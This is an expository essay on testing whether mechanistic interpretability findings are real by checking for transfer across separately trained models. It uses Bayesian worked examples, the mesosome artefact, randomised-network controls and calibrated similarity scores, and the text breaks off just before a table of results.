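# Cross-model transfer as a test of whether an interpretability finding is real

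## What is being tested, and what counts as transfer

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal quantities in a trained neural network track which properties of the input, and how the network turns those quantities into an output. Most findings come from a single network. To check a finding, researchers often take a separately trained network and either look for the same structure there or apply the finding to it and see whether it still works. These are tests of cross-model transfer, and researchers usually trust a finding more once it has passed one.

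*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical small finding, a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. (A token is the unit of text a language model processes, a word or part of one.) The paper compares five networks built like GPT2, an early OpenAI language model. They differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes a training run's starting weights and often its data order. Between 1% and 5% of neurons, including the comma neuron, have a close counterpart in the other networks.

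Finding counterparts of the comma neuron in other models is much stronger evidence for some claims about it than for others. Nobody doubts that the neuron exists, since anyone can print out its values. It is less certain whether the neuron detects commas and whether the model uses that information.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation done in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and produces a new list. Activations are the numbers the layers produce for a given input, and a neuron is one position in one of these lists.

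Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the calculation at one word can draw on an earlier word. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons, work on each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ as

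h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its part. Because each layer only adds, researchers can take the final vector apart into contributions from single components.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but often it corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed set of weights on many activations. The weighted sum of those activations gives the feature's strength on a given input. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a specified computation.

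Two tools come up often. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Each item, called a dictionary feature, has one direction for detecting it in the activations and another for writing it back. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations, or remove from them, to change its behaviour. The most common way to find a candidate direction for refusal, for example, is to take the average activation on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers.

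### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separate networks might learn the same things is older than most of these tools. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy, and the researchers investigated whether they had learned the same features or different ones that performed equally well. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. The researchers hoped that knowing what networks learn would lead to better architectures and training algorithms, and checking interpretations was not their main purpose.

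The version that interpretability researchers now cite comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third is the universality hypothesis. They modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the third of which was badly wrong, and they acknowledged that their evidence for their own third claim was anecdotal. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several families of vision model.

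They cared about the hypothesis mostly because it affects how research should proceed. If it holds strongly, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look things up in it. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that researchers "look for that which is universal." They expected neurons that recur across seeds to be easier to interpret than the rest, and they argued that shared components are probably more fundamental and deserve attention first. This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but a researcher who picked a neuron because it recurs can't later cite the recurrence as further evidence in its favour.

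The hypothesis has "weak" and "strong" forms, but papers define them differently. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) follows a review by Bereska and Gavves, in which strong universality means that all models necessarily converge on the same basic computational units, and weak universality means that the outcome can depend on task, data and architecture. Barez and colleagues instead use "weak" for models that share algorithms and "strong" for models whose internal representations also converge. They read the evidence as supporting the weak form, and the case for the strong form as relying on similarity scores that recent work has found fragile.

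### Four claims inside the word "real"

People who call a finding real may be making different claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the structure is present in the model, that the model uses it, that the researcher has described it correctly, or that other models have it too.

Presence is the easiest to show. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is there. To show use, they have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The two tests can disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) looked at vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping in activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, such swaps flipped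 the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar for dictionary features in a model giving true-or-false answers: many of the features a probe relied on were readouts that did not drive the model's behaviour, though a smaller set influenced both the probe and the model.

Some philosophers would say that a system represents a property only if it uses the information about it. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes them, Harding's 2023 criteria require that the system use the information for a task and that the activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. The paper rejects the requirement about error and objects that tying representation to a task makes the notion less general. So, depending on the writer, "the model represents X" can mean only that information about X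 is present, or also that the model uses it.

Describing a feature correctly is harder still. Olah and colleagues found a single neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A researcher who had seen only the cats would have confidently mislabelled it. Automatic labelling doesn't remove the problem. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a label can predict when a feature activates on new text without establishing what the feature does in the model. They also note that such labels can score highly even on random structure.

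Generality is the only one of the four that transfer tests directly. If all five GPT2 networks computed the comma signal but never used it, the signal would recur in every network and the claim of use would still be false. If the neuron instead responded to breaks between clauses, which commas usually mark, all five counterparts would carry the same wrong label. Olah and colleagues raised a related worry in 2020. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could correlate highly while being importantly different features, so even closely matched features in two networks may not be the same feature.

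Conversely, a quirk of one training run can be present, used by the network and accurately described, yet appear in no other network. When Olah and colleagues defended their reading of the curve detectors, none of their seven arguments involved another network. They generated images that excite the neurons, tested the neurons on synthetic curves, read the curve-detecting pattern off the weights, checked which later neurons use the output, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. Barez and colleagues also treat stability across seeds and causal validity as separate dimensions in their scheme for evaluating interpretability claims.

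### Recurrence, direct transfer and mapped transfer

Researchers use "transfer" to describe three different kinds of experiment. In recurrence, they find the same kind of structure independently in a second model, as Gurnee and colleagues did by comparing neuron activations over 100 million tokens. In direct transfer, they take an object from one model, such as a steering direction, and use it unchanged in another. In mapped transfer, they first translate the object using a map fitted between the two models' activations.

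The distinction matters because networks have no common coordinate system. Li and colleagues note that one can shuffle the neurons within a layer, and the outgoing weights to match, without changing the function the network computes. So there is no reason to expect neuron 945 in one network to resemble neuron 945 in another.

The residual stream allows even more freedom. Suppose a network has activations a and a feature direction v, so that v·a gives the strength of the feature. Rotating every activation by R, and adjusting all the weights that read from or write to the stream to compensate, leaves the outputs unchanged, normalisation details aside. But the feature now lies along Rv, since (Rv)·(Ra) = v·a, and the old direction v measures something else. In a stream of 768 dimensions, a common size for small models, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√768,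 or ±0.04, so direct transfer would miss the feature even though the network still has it.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that, at least in a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, training runs with different seeds learn the same features, but the feature directions match only after a rotation. If so, when a steering direction fails after being moved unchanged from one seed to another, the failure is almost no evidence that the second model lacks the feature. Direct transfer is more likely to work when both models inherited their coordinates from a common ancestor, or when what is transferred is an input, since two vision models can take the same pixels.

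Mapped transfer avoids the problem of models having different coordinates, but some of its success may be due to the map. A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it works only if the two models' geometry already matches. A less constrained map can stretch and squeeze the space, and a flexible enough one could construct the feature from information that the second model holds in quite another form.

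### The same in what respect, and across what change

"The same" needs pinning down as well. Gurnee and colleagues separate four levels, adapting the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis:

- Input-output behaviour: two language models make the same next-token predictions.
- Algorithm: every transformer that learns to sort strings uses the same sorting procedure.
- Information represented: every network keeps track of a token's absolute position in the text.
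- Individual components: different models all contain induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it.

Models that agree at one level may differ at the next. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied how transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. In the Qwen family, a few localised attention heads consistently write the relevant signal across model sizes. In other families, the information emerges much earlier and is spread over many components.

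*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes for comparing components. The examples below use heads that attend to the previous token. Induction heads depend on these heads.

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the component does | Every model has a head that attends to the previous token |
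| Position | Its layer, or its relative depth | These heads sit about halfway through the layers |
| Development | When in training it appears | These heads emerge after about two billion tokens |
| Relation | How it interacts with other components | An induction head in a later layer reads what these heads write |
| Configuration | The region of weight or activation space it occupies | The weights of these heads cluster in one region |

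Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as detail that can strengthen the case. Circuits can match more closely on one axis than on another. Across seeds of the Pythia models, for example, previous-token heads were far more consistent in when they appeared than in where. A paper that reports "the same head" in two models may therefore have checked anywhere from one axis to all five.

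Transfer tests also differ in what changes between the models. Trott identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and any of these can vary, as can size. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the seed. They reasoned that this is the smallest change, so it gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect from larger ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared a transformer with Mamba, a language model whose architecture has no attention heads. They also trained a second set of SAEs on the same transformer, because a difference between two models means little if SAEs trained on the same model differ just as much.

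Models from different developers usually differ in architecture, data and training recipe. A structure that recurs despite all these differences is more impressive than one that recurs when only the random seed changes. A failure to transfer is much harder to interpret. For example, the Qwen circuit for comparing numbers looks different in other model families, but we can't tell from this which of the many differences between the families is responsible.

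## When agreement between models is evidence

Suppose a researcher describes a feature in one network, and a colleague then finds what looks like the same feature in another. How much this should raise their confidence in the description depends on how much more often correctly described features turn up in a second network than misdescribed ones do. If both turn up equally often, the second finding is not evidence that the description is right.

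Bayes' rule makes this exact. Call a finding real if the researcher's description is correct for the network it came from, and spurious if it is not. Then

odds after a recurrence = odds before × P(recurs | real) / P(recurs | spurious)

where the odds are the probability that the finding is real divided by the probability that it is spurious. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

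In an invented example, a researcher thinks a finding has a 0.3 chance of being real (odds of 3 to 7) and that a real finding has a 0.8 chance of recurring in any given model. If spurious findings recur only by accident, with a chance of 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 8. One recurrence raises the probability that the finding is real to about 0.77, and three raise it above 0.99.

Now suppose the models share something that makes spurious findings recur 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. One recurrence raises the probability that the finding is real to about 0.33, and three raise it to about 0.39, so the researcher learns very little from the same three successes.

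| Chance that a real finding recurs | Chance that a spurious one recurs | After one recurrence | After three recurrences | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.995 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Even 0.39 may be too high, because the calculation treats each new model as an independent test. An artefact that the method produced in the first model will probably appear in the next. Suppose instead that one spurious finding in five comes from a common cause and recurs as reliably as a real one, while the other four recur only 10% of the time. The probability that a finding is real is then 0.59 after one recurrence and 0.68 after three, and it can't exceed 0.682 however many more models are tested. The first few models eliminate the accidental findings, leaving real findings and persistent artefacts, and testing more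 models of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

A failure to recur can be evaluated the same way, using the chances of failing instead of the chances of recurring. In the first row of the table, real findings fail 20% of the time and spurious ones 90%, so one failure cuts the probability that a finding is real from 0.3 to 0.09. This large drop depends on the assumption that real structures nearly always recur. If they recur only 30% of the time, as in the last row, one failure lowers the probability from 0.3 to only 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for at most 5% of neurons even when only the seed changed. Failure to recur is therefore the normal result for single neurons, and it is almost no evidence about whether a neuron was described correctly.

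A recurrence in that last row is still fairly good evidence, because the ratio is 3 even though both chances are low. A real structure's chance of recurring also depends on what it does. Trott expects the best candidates to be components closely tied to the model's training task. Induction heads are an example, since looking for earlier repeats is an obvious way to predict the next token. A mechanism for some rare behaviour might be one of many that would have worked, so its absence from other models would be unsurprising.

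### What the models have in common

The most important number is how often spurious findings recur across models. This rate is high whenever the compared models share the source of the mistake, which can be their training data, architecture, common ancestry or the analyst's method.

If nearly all the medical writing in a training set is formal, a feature for formal prose will look like a feature for medicine in every model trained on that text. The researcher's test examples often come from similar sources, so they may not expose the mistake either.

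Models with the same architecture also share abilities they did not learn. A transformer passes information about its input forward even when its weights are random. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) and survives random layers. A probe for nouns and verbs could therefore succeed in ten transformers even if none of them computed anything about grammar.

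The analyst's method can produce agreement between models by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) will produce a dictionary of features from any activations it is given. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. So when SAEs trained on two models both yield features that are easy to label, some of the agreement may come from the SAEs. A researcher who knows what the first model contained can also create agreement by adjusting the search in the second until something similar appears.

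Ancestry matters because many models are fine-tuned from another, which means developers trained an already trained network further. These models can have almost the same activations on the same text, as Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found for variants of one Llama model in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. If a researcher mislabels a direction in the original model, the fine-tuned versions will contain that direction too, and the label will be just as wrong for them.

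Shared ancestry helps support the separate claim that other models have the same structure. Biologists who want to infer that a second system has a mechanism must assume that it resembles the first in the relevant way, and they seem unable to know that without already knowing that it has the mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* describes one way out. Biologists can extend findings about the genetic code from a few species to the rest because all organisms have a common ancestor and the code hardly ever changes. A researcher can reason similarly from a base model to its fine-tuned copies. But if we expect the copies to have a structure because they inherited it, finding it there is a poor check on whether the original description was correct.

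### Robustness and the mesosome

Philosophers of science call a result robust if different ways of reaching it agree, and they have long disagreed about how much evidence robustness provides. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, discussed simplified mathematical models, each false in some respect. If models with different simplifications lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. Levins's slogan was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, adopted the slogan and placed it in a longer tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on a single phenomenon.

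Orzack and Sober (1993) criticized robustness analysis in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they regarded it as a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg replied that a robust theorem does gain some confirmation once its structure is stated clearly.

The objection that comparing models is nonempirical has less force against interpretability. Levins's models were theories about living populations, so comparing them produced no new observations of those populations. A trained network is itself the thing under study, so examining a second one does produce new observations. The problem with the word "independent" still applies fully, however. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to criticism by the philosopher Margherita Harris, agreement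 can raise confidence slightly without full independence, but a high level of confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Similarly, in the worked example, a common cause allowed the probability to rise but limited it to 0.68.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, notes that Bayesian accounts usually treat varied evidence as probabilistically independent. In 2018, Jonah Schupbach proposed instead judging a new test by whether it could rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests had not. Harris argues that this account has limits when the tests are themselves theoretical models, but it is useful for choosing which networks to test. A researcher who suspects that a finding depends on the training data should next examine a model trained on different data, even if ten more models trained on the old data would be easier to get.

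The standard example of a successful robustness argument concerns Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen independent ways of determining it that all gave about the same value. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that atoms must exist, as the common cause of this agreement. In interpretability, the worry is that models agree because of a common cause less interesting than a correct description.

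Perrin's case also differs from most transfer tests because he had thirteen independent methods for measuring one quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts two methods as independent if they use different physical processes and if interpreting their results requires different theoretical assumptions. A typical transfer test applies one method to several networks, which is closer to ordinary replication, and replicable results can still be wrong.

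The encyclopedia's example of a replicable error is the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane structure that microbiologists believed to exist inside bacteria from about 1960 to 1983. It was too small for light microscopes, so all the images came from electron microscopes, which work in a vacuum. Microscopists first had to fix the cells chemically, mostly with osmium tetroxide, protect them from freezing damage, and cut or fracture them. They saw mesosomes under a variety of conditions. Then reports accumulated in which mesosomes did not appear. Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, examined unfixed, unstained frozen sections and confirmed that mesosomes were artefacts, which "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation."

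Philosophers disagree about what the mesosome case shows about robustness. Nicolas Rasmussen began the debate in 1993. By Culp's account in *Defending Robustness* (1994), he argued that microscopists spent 15 years treating images from a variety of preparation techniques as support for the mesosome, then decided that those techniques had created it. Rasmussen concluded that robustness fails as a test of what is real. Culp draws the opposite conclusion from a fuller reading of the research literature, arguing that the more robust body of data ended up supporting the sceptics and that microscopists were right to follow it.

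Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, thinks microscopists decided whether mesosomes were real by asking whether the process that generated an image was reliable, rather than by appealing to robustness. On his account, they changed their minds when experiments showed that the fixatives damage membranes. Marcel Weber's account is simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees the case as an ordinary demonstration that the fixative caused the mesosome.

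Nederbragt (2003) objects that scientists re-examine their methods in this way only after they have begun to doubt the result. Here the doubt came partly from freeze-fracture, which avoids chemical fixation and did not show mesosomes, and partly from biochemists, who could find no function for them. Nederbragt accepts that the earlier belief was reasonable. The chemical fixation techniques differed enough to give it some support, though they had little theoretical independence.

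Jacob Stegenga raises a harder problem with counting agreements. Evidence is often discordant, with some results for the entity and some against, and nobody has a measure of which side is more robust. In the worked example, the same mixed results can raise or lower the probability that a finding is real, depending on how often spurious findings recur. If a finding recurs in three models out of five, that probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.92 when spurious findings recur 10% of the time, but falls to about 0.22 when they recur 70% of the time.

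With osmium as the fixative, a spurious structure was likely to recur however many bacteria researchers fixed. Analysing a second network with the same SAE recipe is a bit like putting another bacterium in the same fixative. Nederbragt's treatment of the evidence suggests that a more independent method would be a better check. Freezing and chemical fixation are different techniques within electron microscopy, whereas biochemistry is independent of it. In interpretability, a probe and an SAE are different techniques for reading activations. An experiment that changes the activations and measures the output has different weaknesses from a probe, so agreement between the two counts for more than agreement between two probes.

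### The same function with different internals

A real finding can also fail to transfer because two networks do the same thing in different ways. Trott notes that such differences in mechanism are well documented in biological nervous systems. The rotated residual stream described earlier is an example in artificial networks, and the general case is simple enough to work out exactly.

Gupta and colleagues consider a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and then computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

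f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now take any invertible H × H matrix Q and build a second network with representation φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights w̃ = Qᵀw. Its output is

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The two networks agree on every possible input, although their internal numbers may look nothing alike.

A change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks' outputs. If disturbing an image changes the first network's output by 5, it changes the second's by 5 as well, whatever Q is. So a shared response to an altered input is evidence that two networks compute similar functions, but their internals may still differ.

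Changes to the representation behave differently. Adding a vector δ inside the first network changes its output by w · δ. Adding the same δ inside the second gives

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

so the effect is the same only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. A case with two dimensions shows how badly this can fail. Let the first network's output be its first internal number, so that w = (1, 0), and let Q be a quarter turn. The second network then stores the negative of that number in second place and reads it from there, flipping the sign back. Adding 1 to the first internal number raises the first network's output by 1 and has no effect at all on the second's.

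To see what usually happens, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and choose the δ that moves the first network's output most for its length. That δ points along w. The share of the effect that carries over is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero, it is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about

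√(2/(πH))

which is roughly 0.035 for H = 512 and 0.012 for H = 4096. A steering vector moved unchanged between two such networks would keep one to four per cent of its strength on average, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way.

As the dimension H grows, the average size of the effect falls only with the square root of H, so quadrupling H halves it. The paper overstates this result by saying that the size falls exponentially. The chance of a large effect does fall exponentially. By the paper's bound, the chance that a tenth or more of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below 3 in a billion at H = 4096.

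A failed direct transfer is therefore very weak evidence against a finding, but a successful one is strong evidence that the two models' coordinates match, because success would otherwise be very unlikely. If the coordinates match because one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, a mislabeled direction would transfer too.

Mapped transfer works perfectly in this idealised setting. If a researcher can work out Q, adding Q⁻¹δ instead of δ to the second network restores the full effect, since (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹δ) = w · δ. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation, and if two networks have learned different things, no matrix will turn one representation into the other.

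### Testing against randomised networks

Microscopists were slow to recognize the mesosome as an artifact, partly because they had no bacterium that they knew to be free of mesosomes. Interpretability researchers can create an equivalent control by giving a network random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if a method reports a learned mechanism in it, the method is at fault.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers routinely test their explanations against such networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions.

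The proposed test needs a score for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or how closely a circuit reproduces the model's outputs. The researcher computes the score on the trained network, then randomises the weights of B copies and runs the whole method again on each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

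In the paper's first demonstration, probes used each layer of BERT, an early Google language model, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer did much better than random guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results of 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised networks. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it comes with the tokens and the comparison measures only what training added.

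The third demonstration repeated a well-known experiment in which a probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations on their names. This time the random versions of the model, Pythia-160m, kept the trained token embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random layers, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. So the model does build up some representation of geography, but comparing the probe only with random guessing would have overstated the layers' contribution, because much of the information was already in the embeddings.

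The same control could provide a measured value for one of the invented numbers in the worked example. If researchers randomise both networks, run their full matching procedure on the pair and count how often it reports a match, they can estimate how often the architecture and the method alone make spurious findings recur. If they published this rate, readers would have good reason to take the agreement seriously at 1% and to discount it at 70%.

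The paper calls the test a "low bar," and other errors would get through it. A random network isn't trained on the data, so comparing against one can't reveal a mistake that the data caused. The feature for formal prose that is mistaken for a medical feature would have no counterpart in a random network, so it would pass the test with the wrong label. An explanation that beats random networks may also still fit the trained network poorly.

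The main concern is cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looking for the circuit switches off everything outside a candidate and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuit containing only A passes perfectly, and so does the circuit containing only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and play identical roles.

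Comparison with random networks wouldn't help either, since both circuits would beat almost any of them. Finding the same circuit in a second network also wouldn't help. If the second network had the same two pathways and the researcher's software happened to check A first, the software would report the circuit containing only A in both networks.

Different interventions identify the correct circuit here. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit containing only B would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so the network must use both. It is obvious which nodes to set in this example, but finding the interventions that separate the candidates is still an open problem in large networks, where backup pathways may become active only in some contexts.

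## Scores that compare whole representations

Many comparisons between networks use all the activations at a layer rather than a particular feature or circuit. Researchers run the same inputs through two networks, record the activations at one layer of each, and compute a score for how similar the two sets are. The best-known recent claim that separately trained models converge is based on such scores. Some of these scores are high even for networks with nothing in common, so a raw score means little unless we know what score to expect by chance.

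Running two networks on the same n inputs and recording one layer from each gives two tables of activations, X and Y. Each table has a row for each input and a column for each neuron, so X has n rows and d_x columns, and Y has n rows and d_y columns. Row i is the same input in both tables, but the columns don't correspond because the networks have no common coordinate system. Most scores are therefore computed by finding which inputs lie close together within each network and then comparing the two patterns. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change the score either.

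### Two scores and a small example

To compute centered kernel alignment (CKA), researchers first subtract each column's average, which gives X_c and Y_c. The linear version of the score is

CKA = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ · ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The matrix X_cᵀY_c has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each network, and the entry measures how far the two rise and fall together across the inputs. Dividing by the lower terms keeps the score between 0 and 1. If each layer has a single neuron, CKA is just the square of their ordinary correlation.

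Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores exact distances. For each input i, it takes the k inputs closest to i in the first network, N_X(i), and the k closest in the second, N_Y(i), and averages the fraction they share:

overlap = (1/n) · Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here is an invented example with six inputs and one neuron per network.

| | dog | cat | car | van | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
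| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Network B | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Both networks put the dog next to the cat, the car next to the van and the rose next to the tulip, so with k = 1 the overlap is 1. But they differ in whether the animals or the vehicles are in the middle. The correlation between the two rows is about 0.51, so CKA is only 0.26. With k = 2, each input has only one of its two nearest neighbours in common across the networks, and the overlap drops to 0.5. The same pair of networks can look identical or quite different depending on the score and its settings, and much of the recent dispute about convergence is over which score and settings to trust.

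### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different goals and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns from enough of either will recover something about that world.

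Their first test used neighbour overlap with k = 10 to compare 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 benchmark tasks were more similar to one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The score measured whether images that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. For each pair of models, they reported the score for the pair of layers that matched best. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models.

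The highest overlap Huh and colleagues reached in this second test was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. That is far above chance but far from full agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that has to do many tasks. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, a tendency that the researchers expect to grow with model size.

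They also work through an idealised case mathematically. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images as for text, so a network trained on either ends up with the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and the argument then no longer strictly applies. In line with this, more detailed captions matched the images better.

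If the hypothesis is right, models agree partly because they have learned the structure of the same world, which is the kind of common cause an interpretability researcher would hope for. Huh and colleagues also mention less welcome causes, such as developers' shared preferences and the hardware they design models for.

The evidence also depended on the choice of score from the start. In an appendix, Huh and colleagues report finding only a very weak trend in their early attempts with CKA, even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters little.

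### How larger models get higher scores by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why bigger models can score higher without having more in common.

One is width, the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose the activations in two layers are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Over a limited number of inputs, any two neurons will still appear slightly related, and the expected square of their measured covariance is 1/(n−1). There are d_x·d_y pairs of neurons, so the expected sum of the squares is

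d_x·d_y / (n−1)

This sum is the numerator of the CKA formula, apart from a scaling factor that cancels. The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly. For n inputs and two layers of width d, the chance level is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for layers of 768 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. This increase would look like strong convergence in larger models, even if the models were unrelated. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, which lowers these figures but doesn't remove the problem.

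Width also inflates the score when two models are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity. With far more dimensions than inputs, the inputs are all almost equally far apart, so any two networks have nearly the same pattern of distances.

Neighbour overlap largely avoids this. Each of the k neighbours in one network has a k/(n−1) chance of also being among the k neighbours in an unrelated network, regardless of the width of the layers. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

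The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so researchers often compare every pair and report the best score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 noisy scores will usually be well above the average. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models made of unrelated random layers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for those with 2. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects combine.

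### Calibrating by shuffling

Their correction is a permutation test. For images and captions it works like this:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image goes with a random one. Use the same shuffle at every layer, recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of all the highest scores, including s.
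4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2. Shuffling breaks the link between each image and its caption but changes nothing inside either network, so the shuffled scores reflect the same widths, number of layers and search for the best pair. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best isn't enough, because the search still pushes the result up.

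This control shuffles the sentences, whereas *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised networks. Two untrained transformers may represent the same sentences as similar because both pass along information about the words. Shuffling the sentences would destroy that similarity between the networks, so the similarity would count as above chance. A calibrated score above zero is evidence that two networks respond to the inputs in related ways, but training may not be the reason.

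Gröger and colleagues then repeated the image and caption experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. In the table below, unbiased CKA includes a standard correction for small samples. Procrustes similarity, which they computed on fewer models, measures how well one set of activations fits the other after the best possible rotation.

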